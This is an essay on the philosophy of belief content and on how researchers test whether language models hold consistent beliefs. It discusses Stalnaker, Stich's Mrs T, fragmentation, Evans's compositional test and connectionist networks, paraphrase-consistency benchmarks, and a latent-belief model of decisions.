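Robert Stalnaker defends a simple account of content that uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. On this account, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Writing ⟦p⟧ for the set of worlds where p is true, the rule is:

p and q have the same content if and only if ⟦p⟧ = ⟦q⟧.

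Philosophers call this content *coarse-grained*, because it ignores every difference between sentences except a difference in when they would be true.

The main alternative is *structured* content, which has parts arranged in a certain way, somewhat as a sentence does. The content of "Anna admires Ben" might consist of Anna, Ben and the relation of admiring, with Anna as the admirer. Two sentences then have the same content only if their contents have the same parts in the same arrangement.

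Bertrand Russell and Salmon disagree about how closely the arrangement should follow the grammar. Salmon explains in *Illogical Belief* that Russell thought phrases such as "the author of *Waverley*" look like single units in a sentence but don't contribute a single unit to its content. Russell extended this idea to ordinary names, so on his view the grammar of nearly any sentence is a very rough guide to the structure of its content. Salmon's own theory stays much closer to the grammar.

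An active sentence and its passive version, such as "the baker burned the cake" and "the cake was burned by the baker", are true in the same worlds, so they have the same coarse-grained content. They also have the same structured content if both consist of the baker, the cake and the relation of burning, with the baker doing the burning. If the structure follows the grammar more strictly, "was burned by" may stand for a separate relation, in which case the structured contents differ. But it is hard to imagine a competent English speaker who believes one sentence and doubts the other, which is a reason not to follow the grammar that strictly.

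The sentences "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" also have the same coarse-grained content, as long as both describe the scene from the same viewpoint. On a structured account, the answer depends on whether being left of something and being right of something are two relations or one relation described in two ways. A child who has learned "left" but not "right" could believe that A is left of B and have no opinion about whether B is right of A, which favours counting them as two relations. Herrmann and Levinstein require a method of reading beliefs to treat their two sentences about the cup and the dog alike. This is reasonable for a system that has mastered both words, but if a system hasn't, different results for the two sentences may be accurate.

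Logically equivalent formulas separate the accounts more sharply. Take these two, where ↔ means "if and only if":

p ↔ (q ↔ r)

(p ↔ q) ↔ r

Suppose p is "the oven is on", q is "the door is shut" and r is "the light is on". Both formulas are true when exactly one of these claims is true or when all three are, and false otherwise. They therefore have the same coarse-grained content, but their structured contents differ because the parts are combined in a different order. Few people could see that the formulas are equivalent without working through the cases, and someone might well accept one while doubting the other. This is easy to describe if the formulas have different structured contents, but on the coarse-grained account there is only one content to accept or doubt.

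An even stranger consequence of the coarse-grained account is that everyone believes everything that follows from their beliefs, including every theorem of mathematics. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. Let B be the set of worlds that fit everything a person believes. The person believes p when p is true in every world in B (B ⊆ ⟦p⟧). If they believe both P and "if P then Q", then both are true in every world in B, so Q is too, and the person believes Q. The same reasoning applies to everything else that follows from their beliefs.

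One of Stalnaker's replies is that people who doubt a theorem lack information about language, namely which set of worlds the formula expresses. Schwarz cautions in *Logical omniscience* that whether people fail to believe a necessary truth depends on the theory we use to describe them. We observe only that they say they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, complain about correct change after miscounting it, or make stupid moves in chess. A model's different answers to the two formulas would be the same sort of evidence. They might show that it has two beliefs, that it has misread a formula, or that it can't do the logic.

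Structure alone doesn't solve Frege's puzzle. If the parts of a content are the objects themselves, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" have the same content, since both contain Venus and brightness. Their contents differ only if the parts are something finer, such as Frege's senses, but then Kripke's objection to senses applies again.

### Mrs T

Content may also depend on what else a person believes. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs T, who had followed politics closely as a young woman and was deeply shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was, and she didn't know whether she had died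 herself.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost all of them said no. He then supposes that her illness erased memories but left her reasoning intact, and that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" was still stored in her brain. The sentence would have kept all its causal powers. If someone had restored her other memories, she would have used it to infer that McKinley was dead. So a theory that classifies beliefs only by their causal powers implies that she still had the belief. Stich concludes that content is *holistic*, meaning that what a belief is about, or whether it counts as a belief that *p*, depends on the person's wider network of beliefs.

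It is also hard to say when Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Stich argues in *A Content Theory of Belief* that no such moment exists, because having the same content is a matter of being similar enough. On his account, when I say that someone believes that *p*, I mean roughly that they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead me to say "p" sincerely. Two such states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. Context determines which of these matters most.

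To show this, Stich changes the story so that Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. The experimenters tell her to stop the shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. It now seems natural to say she pressed it because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Her state hasn't changed, but the story now draws attention to her ability to act on it and away from everything she has forgotten.

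A quiz-show producer might say that a young contestant knows that E = mc² if all that matters is whether she will give the right answer. We would hesitate to say so if she needed the equation to solve a physics problem. Such judgments needn't be vague once we have fixed the purpose. A visitor walking through a gallery may consider two paintings similar, while an expert looking for a forgery may consider them very different.

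Stich relies mostly on his own intuitions and those of people he asked informally, and he warns that slight changes in a question can reverse them. Hewson, who disputes part of his account, collected empirical evidence on the everyday concept of belief and found that people favour a *narrow* concept, on which beliefs depend on what is inside the believer. That challenges Stich's claim that reference to things outside the head matters, but it is less of a problem for his point about Mrs T, whose missing memories would have been inside her head.

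If Stich is right, agreement between paraphrases can't by itself show that a model believes what its words would normally express. A model could answer every rewording of "What happened to McKinley?" correctly and still resemble Mrs T. To find out, a tester would also have to ask about death and assassination.

### Beliefs in fragments

A person can accept sentences that can't all be true even when the sentences clearly have compatible subjects and plain meanings. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so at least one of these beliefs had to be false. Yet he never believed the conjunction of all three.

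Lewis's explanation is that his beliefs were in overlapping *fragments*, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the street and railroad were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. He counts a person as believing whatever is true according to at least one fragment, and the conjunction of all three beliefs wasn't true according to any. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

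Fragmentation also helps with the problem of logical omniscience. Stalnaker allows a person to have several belief states, each with its own set of worlds. If P is true throughout one set and "if P then Q" is true throughout another, Q need not be true throughout either. The person can then believe both premises without believing the conclusion.

But this works only when the premises are in different fragments. The two formulas about the oven are true in the same worlds, so any fragment that includes one includes the other. Stalnaker still needs his claim about language, or some other account, to explain why someone accepts only one of them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach on which people have limited access to information because of how they process representations. On that approach, someone could have all the information in one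 place and still need to work out that the formulas are equivalent.

Fragmentation doesn't fit Pierre very well either. Lewis's conflict disappeared once he considered his beliefs together, but however long Pierre considers "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty" together, he will conclude that they are about two cities.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops the idea into a theory of decisions. It represents a single state of mind by a family of *credence functions*, each of which assigns degrees of confidence to various claims. Each function is paired with a *choice condition*, the kind of situation in which the person relies on it. The person chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to the credence function for the situation. For example, many English speakers can't think of a word ending in "mt" but agree immediately that "dreamt"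 is one, because the information is available to them only when they are shown the word. Elga and Rayo also assume that obvious logical facts become available in batches as a person's attention shifts.

This approach distinguishes fragments by the conditions under which someone can use information. Fragments would explain nothing if we added a condition whenever an answer didn't fit. If the kitchen assistant answers 350 to one wording and 450 to another, we could give it one fragment for each wording, but we could do the same for a model that answers at random. Saying that the assistant has a 450 fragment for a certain wording would only restate that it answers 450 to that wording.

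A claim about fragments is more useful if it also predicts new answers. Suppose we credit the assistant with a separate fragment for programming. It should then use 450 in other programs about cakes and set baking times that make sense at 450. Correcting it in a conversation about recipes might not change its code. If these predictions hold, the fragment explains several results at once. But if we have to add a new fragment for every failure, it would be better to call the assistant inconsistent or, as Schwitzgebel would, an in-between case.

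### What a set of paraphrases must hold fixed

At a minimum, paraphrases should be true in exactly the same circumstances. "What temperature do cakes bake at?" and "How hot should the oven be before the batter goes in?" are close to being paraphrases, but a baker who starts with a very hot oven and then turns it down would give different answers to them without being inconsistent. The same is true of a model whose answers are based on this method.

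The words also have to refer to the same things. American biscuits bake in a very hot oven, while British biscuits, which Americans call cookies, usually need a cooler one. If asked what temperature to bake biscuits at, a model could answer 450°F to a user who writes like an American and 350°F to one who writes like a Londoner, and be right both times. What words such as "I", "here" and "left" refer to also depends on the speaker or the viewpoint. If a tester replaces one name with another, it helps to check separately whether the model knows that they name the same thing.

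A paraphrase with the same truth conditions can still be a poor test of the same belief if answering it takes extra work. A model might believe that cakes bake at 350°F but give the wrong temperature in Celsius because it converts the figure badly. Testers can check for this by asking it to convert temperatures unrelated to cakes. They should also check that the model understands the concepts in each version, as Mrs T's case suggests, and decide in advance how much understanding their purpose requires.

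Finally, testers should avoid changing the wording and the situation at the same time. If one version of the question appears in a chat about recipes and another in a request for code, a difference between the answers could be due to either. Testers can put both versions into both situations. If the answer changes with the situation under both wordings, the model may have separate fragments for recipes and code. If it changes with the wording in both situations, they should recheck whether the two sentences have the same content for the model.

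## Whether a distributed network can hold a separate state for each belief

Suppose a tester has chosen good paraphrases and a model answers 350°F to all of them. One state may have produced every answer, or each wording may have its own state, like the separate entries in Blockhead's database. The answers would be the same either way, so the tester needs other evidence to tell which is true. The philosopher Gareth Evans described this kind of evidence in 1981. He was writing about how people understand sentences, but his method works for beliefs too.

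### A language of a hundred sentences

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains and criticises Evans's example of a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so the language has 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

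One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another theory is *compositional*, meaning that it derives the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and it needs only 21 axioms. Ten specify whom the names stand for, and ten specify what the predicates are true of. The last makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate is true of whoever its name stands for. Both theories assign the same meaning to any given sentence, so a fluent speaker's use of the language fits both.

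Evans thought that they still make different claims about the speaker's insides. If the list is right, the speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the compositional theory is right, the speaker has 20, one for each word. Two of these states explain how the speaker reacts to any given sentence, and each state helps explain reactions to ten sentences. (The 21st axiom gets no state of its own, because someone with the 20 states is already disposed to combine the words correctly.)

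Learning and forgetting can reveal which structure a speaker has. A speaker with a state for each word who has learned "Fa" and "Gb" can understand "Fb" on first hearing it, while a speaker with a list has to learn "Fb" separately. If illness destroys the first speaker's state for "a", that speaker loses the ten sentences that contain "a" and keeps the other 90. The speaker with a list could lose "Fa" alone.

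Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a general account of tacit knowledge, which guides people who can't put it into words. According to the summary in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994), the causal structure inside the person must match the logical structure of the theory they tacitly know. Each premise has its own inner element, and beliefs that depend on the same premise disappear or change together. If our speaker comes to think that "a" names Harry, they should then take all ten sentences containing "a" to be about Harry.

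When responses have a common cause, a system should acquire, lose and revise them together. If one state produces all the cake answers, correcting the model under one wording should also change its answers to the others, and probably its oven code, whereas if each wording has its own state, the tester would have to correct them one at a time. Researchers now run experiments like this on language models.

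According to Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Davies also required the shared mechanism to be what takes the system from the inputs to the outputs in line with the pattern. He thought it was not enough for the mechanism to appear somewhere along the way. For example, every answer a language model gives passes through its final layer, but that doesn't make the final layer its belief about cakes.

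The test can mislead in both directions. Two separate states may change together because the training or damage that affects one also affects the other. A system with two copies of the same fact may lose one and go on answering as before. Wright adds that the test doesn't favour the compositional theory. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a claim about causes, such as that a single state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a". That would explain the same pattern of learning and loss without saying that the state means anything. I think this matters for language models because finding a common cause of the cake answers doesn't show that the cause has the content that cakes bake at 350°F.

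Evans also denied that a state like this is automatically a belief. A rat that once got sick from a food will avoid it. We might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but its state only ever makes it avoid the food. A person with that belief might warn their family, poison a rival, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. Evans held that beliefs serve indefinitely many projects, depending on what else the person believes and wants. The state for "a" is closer to the rat's, because it only helps the speaker interpret sentences. Similarly, a state that made a model answer 350°F to every rewording, but had no effect on its recipes, code or plans, would be a common cause of those answers but not much of a belief.

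### Propositional modularity

Evans's test assumes that there could be separate states to find. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have none. "Folk psychology" is the philosophers' name for our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues claimed that this practice is committed to *propositional modularity*, which says that beliefs are:

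- *functionally discrete*: someone can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
- *semantically interpretable*: each belief has a content, and we use the content to predict what people will do or think next. If people believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then learn that there is snow in the mountains, they typically conclude that the train will be late.
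- *causally active*: beliefs help to produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour. A belief can do this on one occasion and play no part on another.

Their example of a belief that plays no part in a piece of reasoning involves Inspector Clouseau. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he used.

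Egan accepts something like propositional modularity but points out that people rarely gain or lose a belief strictly on its own. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. Functional discreteness therefore has to allow for a belief's obvious consequences being gained or lost along with it.

Many older models of memory have a separate state for each belief. In a *semantic network*, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes that proposition and leaves the others intact, and researchers can check whether a given memory search activated the node.

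### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that works differently. Network A judged sixteen sentences about animals, ten of them true and six false. It had sixteen input units, one output unit and four *hidden* units in between. Each sentence became a string of sixteen digits, and each digit switched one input unit on or off:

| Sentence | Digits for the animal | Digits for the feature | Correct output |
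|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

They trained the network by back-propagation, which works backwards from each error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Network A also generalised a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", although neither sentence was in its training set.

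The network stores information about dogs and fur, but no part of it stores only that. The last input unit, for example, is on for nine of the sixteen sentences, those about fur, paws, fleas or gills. Changing a weight on a connection from that unit could affect all nine answers, and changing a weight between a hidden unit and the output could affect all sixteen. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer.

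They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would add one node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks represent that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But Ramsey and colleagues thought that network theory could describe no feature shared by all these networks that could underlie a law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

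The input coding does allow one exception, because the ninth and tenth input units are on for "Fish have eggs" and off for the other sixteen sentences. A unit that is off contributes nothing, so one could change the weights leading from those two units until Network B rejected "Fish have eggs", and its other sixteen answers would stay the same. The same method could add the sentence to Network A. This is an accident of the coding, and the change would probably also affect an untrained sentence such as "Dogs have eggs", so the weights are more like Evans's state for a predicate than a stored belief about fish. Still, it is possible to remove a single sentence from a network that uses most of its weights for many sentences at once.

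Storage in these networks is *distributed*, meaning that each piece of information is spread over many weights, and *superpositional*, meaning that the same weights store many pieces of information. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Daniel Haybron argues that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored information, superposition is the cause. That seems right, because a belief distributed over a thousand weights that did nothing else could still be removed without affecting any other belief.

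Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like Network A, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They took no position on whether it does. They also limited the claim to networks offered as psychological theories in their own right. A network might instead *implement* a more traditional system, as a computer's circuits implement a word processor, and that system could then contain the separate beliefs. *Connectionism isn't magic*, a reply to their paper, argues that even the kind of network they describe can supplement a theory built on folk psychology's beliefs and desires instead of competing with it.

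### Beliefs as patterns of activation

Network A might store its sentences separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code like this in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics must show that such a code is likely.

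Some critics proposed identifying each belief with a pattern of activation in the network's hidden units. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this leaves out standing beliefs, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, which you have probably held for years. People have thousands of these at once, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

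Activations could still be occurrent beliefs. Egan suggests, much as Chalmers later did, that connection strengths underlie standing beliefs instead, and she sees no reason why both kinds of belief should have the same explanation.

Other critics suggested that a standing belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain sentence. Such a disposition does last, but Ramsey and colleagues object that the dispositions in Network A aren't separable, since the same weights underlie all of them. They see no way to say that the disposition for the train sentence contributed to Clouseau's conclusion while the one for the hotel sentence did not.

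The philosopher Andy Clark has a less demanding standard for what counts as finding a belief. In *Dealing in Futures*, he argues that if a network has a region of its activation space dedicated to the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, it is hard to see what more anyone could want from an inner item that corresponds to that belief. But he doubts that single networks will have regions for such familiar contents. Brain damage can cause strange and very specific losses, which suggests to him that an ordinary ability, such as recognising a face, depends on many specialised systems whose individual jobs have no everyday names.

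Activations also raise the problem of how similar two patterns must be to count as the same state. In a network described by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another but have no strictly identical part in common. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports a more extreme case from Clark's work, a network built by Jeffrey Elman to predict the next word in a sequence. This network represents a word differently every time it occurs, because the context is part of the representation. The activations of language models also vary with context, so a researcher has to find something that the patterns for two paraphrases share and then check whether it has the same function in each.

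Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. Davies thought we ordinarily suppose that both inferences come from one mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and that this mastery is a common inner state. If a distributed network has no such state, Davies argued, it has no concepts and therefore no beliefs, which threatens the idea that it thinks at all. Egan agrees that we suppose a common *capacity* but denies that everyday thinking includes any view about the mechanism behind it. She thinks different patterns of activation could realise the same mastery of a concept.

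### Whether "belief" implies separate parts

Egan makes the same kind of reply to Ramsey and colleagues, whose argument she sets out in four steps:

1. The network has no distinct, identifiable part that represents an individual proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. But folk psychology says that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
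4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

She argues that the second step doesn't follow from the first, because something spread across a network can still cause things. A belief could be a cause even if the complicated structure behind it had no place in network theory. She compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, and they could be right even if the chemical structure that realises the gene has no special significance in biochemistry.

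Egan also doesn't think that folk psychology includes a theory of how the brain stores beliefs. By the age of six or seven, children are good at explaining people's behavior by what they believe and want, but there is no evidence that they have views about how beliefs are stored. She does think that beliefs must be inner causes of behavior, so a robot that behaved just like a person because Martians were steering it by remote control would not have beliefs of its own. Except in cases like that, she thinks nothing about our cognitive architecture would show that we lack beliefs.

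Clark goes further and rejects the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. In *Dealing in Futures*, he suggests that when we say someone believes something, we describe a whole body of skills and likely responses, which may have many different internal sources. This is close to dispositional accounts of belief. To exclude machines like Blockhead, he adds that a believer must be able to recognise its own past mistakes in using a concept, and must have some conscious experience. Stich objects that his cat would probably fail the requirement about mistakes, and that members of his family would insist that it has beliefs.

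Clark also proposed a way to identify which beliefs caused an action without finding them inside the system. On his proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls emergency services would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

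Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* with a case in which Clouseau infers from his belief about the train that the butler was lying, and never thinks of the hotel. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the belief about the train as the cause. Stich notes that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that could each lead them to the same conclusion.

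The problem also arises in experiments on language models. A model may be able to get the oven temperature from either a stored fact about cakes or a remembered recipe. If researchers remove each one separately and the code still contains 350, they may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show that the model needs at least one of them, but not which one it used originally. To find out, researchers would have to examine the original run, for instance by changing the activations partway through, when it may be too late for the model to use the other source.

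### What experiments on a network can settle

Experiments on a network cannot show whether folk psychology is committed to separate inner states, because that depends on what people mean by "belief". In his 1994 review, Stich says that philosophers, himself included, had been wrong to try to answer the question by reflection alone. He thinks it needs serious empirical study.

Stich also came to doubt the last step of the case against beliefs, which infers that there are no beliefs because folk psychology is wrong about a great deal. Beliefs might still exist, as the planets do even though ancient astronomers were wrong about them, or they might turn out not to exist, like phlogiston. Stich had once hoped that a correct theory of reference would settle which comparison fits. He now thinks that there may be no correct theory in cases like this, in which case "there are no beliefs" would be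 neither true nor false.

Researchers can investigate whether a given network has separate states. After changing a model's answer about the temperature for baking cakes, they can check whether other answers that depend on that temperature also change, which is Evans's test for a common cause. They can also check whether its answers about bread or the boiling point of water stay the same, as functional discreteness requires. If the model's beliefs are thoroughly superposed, the change will spread to answers that have nothing to do with cakes.

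We can't tell from a network with four hidden units, trained on sixteen sentences, which result to expect from a large language model. If researchers can change the cake answers together without changing the others, they have good evidence of a separate state, at least for that fact. If they can't, they have weaker evidence against one, because their method may be too crude to find it.

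## Testing for one belief by behaviour

An evaluator who can't look inside a model can still ask it many questions and compare the answers. If the answers come from one belief, they should match across paraphrases of a question, and answers to different questions that depend on the same fact should be consistent. Agreement across paraphrases is easier to score, so researchers tested it first.

### Scoring paraphrases

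In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a test made of 328 sentence patterns about 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the channel that first showed it. They gave a model "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", each followed by a blank, and checked whether it filled both blanks with the same channel. Their consistency score is the percentage of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer.

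A set of n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one odd answer can lower the score a lot. If the kitchen assistant answered 350 to three of its four wordings and 450 to the other, only three of the six pairs would agree, and it would score 50 per cent. With one odd answer out of ten, it would score 80 per cent.

The researchers left out relations with several right answers when they measured consistency, because different answers to the same question can both be correct. If a model outputs that Greece borders Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another, the two answers don't contradict each other.

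The most consistent model tested, a large version of Google's BERT, gave matching answers for 61 per cent of pairs of paraphrases. It got only 29.5 per cent of facts right under every wording. BERT is very weak by today's standards, but the comparison with a simpler system is still relevant. That system always gave the most common answer for a relation, and it scored 100 per cent for consistency although it was right only 23 per cent of the time. Such a system might answer that everyone was born in London, however the question was worded. Because it gives the same answer for every person, its consistency is no evidence of a belief about anyone's birthplace.

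A model that gets everything right will also be perfectly consistent, whatever produces its answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) accounts for this by sorting pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then checking whether a method improves consistency beyond what its accuracy explains. Pairs with two wrong answers seem especially informative. If the assistant answered 425 to two wordings, that would suggest a shared source more strongly than two correct answers of 350, although a common mistake in its training text could also have produced the same error twice.

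Another way to separate consistency from accuracy is to ask questions with several right answers and see whether the model keeps choosing the same one. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) did this with number sequences that have more than one valid continuation. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one. More capable models chose more consistently across contexts. But a model that chose fairly consistently still gave the other correct answers a non-trivial probability, so a model's answer can be stable while its internal state still supports several answers.

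Some researchers now use paraphrases to check that a model knows an answer before they test it further. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) starts from 1,500 factual questions and counts a model as knowing an answer only if it gets both the original question and an independent paraphrase right. The researchers then test whether pressure changes the answer. The paraphrase check keeps them from blaming the pressure for mistakes the model would have made anyway.

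A model may answer two wordings of a question the same way because it has memorised the reply. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) therefore adds questions about neighbouring facts. It estimates the probability that a model's belief is "structured" rather than "unstructured", given that the model gets both the target fact and its neighbours right. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested simple inferences by asking models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. They counted a model as coherent if it answered yes to all three, and incoherent if it answered yes only to the first two, which were the premises. They excluded examples where the model answered no to either premise. Larger models were only somewhat more coherent, and the most coherent was Claude Instant 1.2, which was small even at the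 time.

Ward and colleagues call question-answering a narrow window into a model's beliefs, much as Moore and Botterill complained about quiz games.

### One fact in several languages

Translating a question changes its wording more than any paraphrase in the same language does. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended ParaRel to 45 languages and found much worse consistency outside English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that the problem persists in four more recent models, including Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers asked each question many times in each language, converted the answers to English and compared how often each answer came up. These frequencies differed systematically between languages. Comparing them can reveal differences that a single answer per language would miss, such as when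 a model nearly always answers 350 in English but in Bulgarian answers 350 only slightly more often than 450.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures the share that it also judges correctly in another language. If a model gets 80 claims right in English and 60 of those right in German, it scores 75 per cent. An ordinary agreement score would also give credit for claims that the model got wrong in both languages.

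Some of these failures look like Pierre's trouble with London and Londres. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely answered consistently across languages when they failed to connect a thing's names in those languages. Adding the subject's English name to a question in another language made the answers substantially more accurate and consistent. Telling Pierre that Londres is London would have roughly the same effect.

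Developers can also train models to be consistent, but the consistency may not carry over to other kinds of answer. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that improved consistency most didn't transfer to free-form answers. A form of reinforcement learning that pooled rewards across languages transferred best. A high score on the format used in training may therefore reflect a habit of answering consistently in that format.

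### One number behind sixteen responses

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder compare responses that may differ but ought to depend on the same belief, whereas paraphrase tests only compare responses that ought to be the same. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would have the higher average result.

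They gave each model sixteen separate prompts about every case:

| Kind of response | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of probability | 3 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one |
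| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The examples in the last three rows are *framings* of the same decision. At a probability of one third, the expected gain from the bet is 2 × 1/3 and the expected loss is 1 × 2/3, so they cancel. Anyone who cares only about the average result should therefore bet whenever the probability is above one third, which is the same threshold for screening as in the other two instructions. The remaining prompts repeat the pattern at 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

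Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen responses with a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient has kidney disease. Each patient has one *z*, which applies to all sixteen responses. Their statistical model treats the responses as independent of one another once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for everything that links them. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

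logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means that the language model acts, for instance by recommending screening or accepting the bet. The *logit* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Each of the thirteen decisions has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of acting = e<sup>α</sup> × (odds of the belief)<sup>β</sup>

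A higher α makes the model more likely to act at any level of belief, and a higher β makes its choices depend more sharply on the belief. The model's *threshold* for the decision is the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to act or not, which occurs when logit(*z*) = −α/β.

Suppose that *z* = 0.6 for some patient and that β = 2 for two decisions. The odds of the belief are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and their square is 2.25. If α = 1.386 for the first decision, then e<sup>α</sup> is 4 and the odds of acting are 4 × 2.25 = 9 to 1, so the model acts 90 per cent of the time and its threshold is 1/3. If α = 0 for the second decision, the odds of acting are 2.25 to 1, so the model acts about 69 per cent of the time and its threshold is 1/2.

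For a patient with *z* = 0.4, the same formulas give a 64 per cent chance of acting in the first decision and a 31 per cent chance in the second. The model would usually screen this patient under the first instruction and decline under the second, although its degree of belief is the same. So different choices don't by themselves show that a model has two beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes screening more likely. If β were zero, the belief would not affect the decision, and if it were negative, the model would screen patients less often the more strongly it believed they were ill. If negative values were allowed, *z* could accurately predict the choices of a model that regularly acted against its beliefs, and that accuracy would look like evidence of coherence.

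Any model would pass the test if the formula could take any form. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns, and someone could give each pattern its own value of *z*, along with a rule for reading the decisions off that value. One number would then reproduce any model's choices, even if the model chose by tossing coins, but nobody would call that number a degree of belief. Wilder makes the general point in an essay: a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and we can make any behaviour look rational if we may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. So we need some standard for how a belief ought to affect what a system does, which the formula provides through the positive β and the simple curve.

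### How well the number predicts

The researchers fitted α, β and the other constants on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

One measure of success was *concordance*, the share of patient pairs that the prediction puts in the right order. It counts only pairs for which the model responded differently, such as one patient it screened and one it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and for highly capable models concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains. The other measure, R², is the share of the variation in the responses that the prediction accounts for, and for these models it was between 60 and 90 per cent. Both measures were much lower for less capable models.

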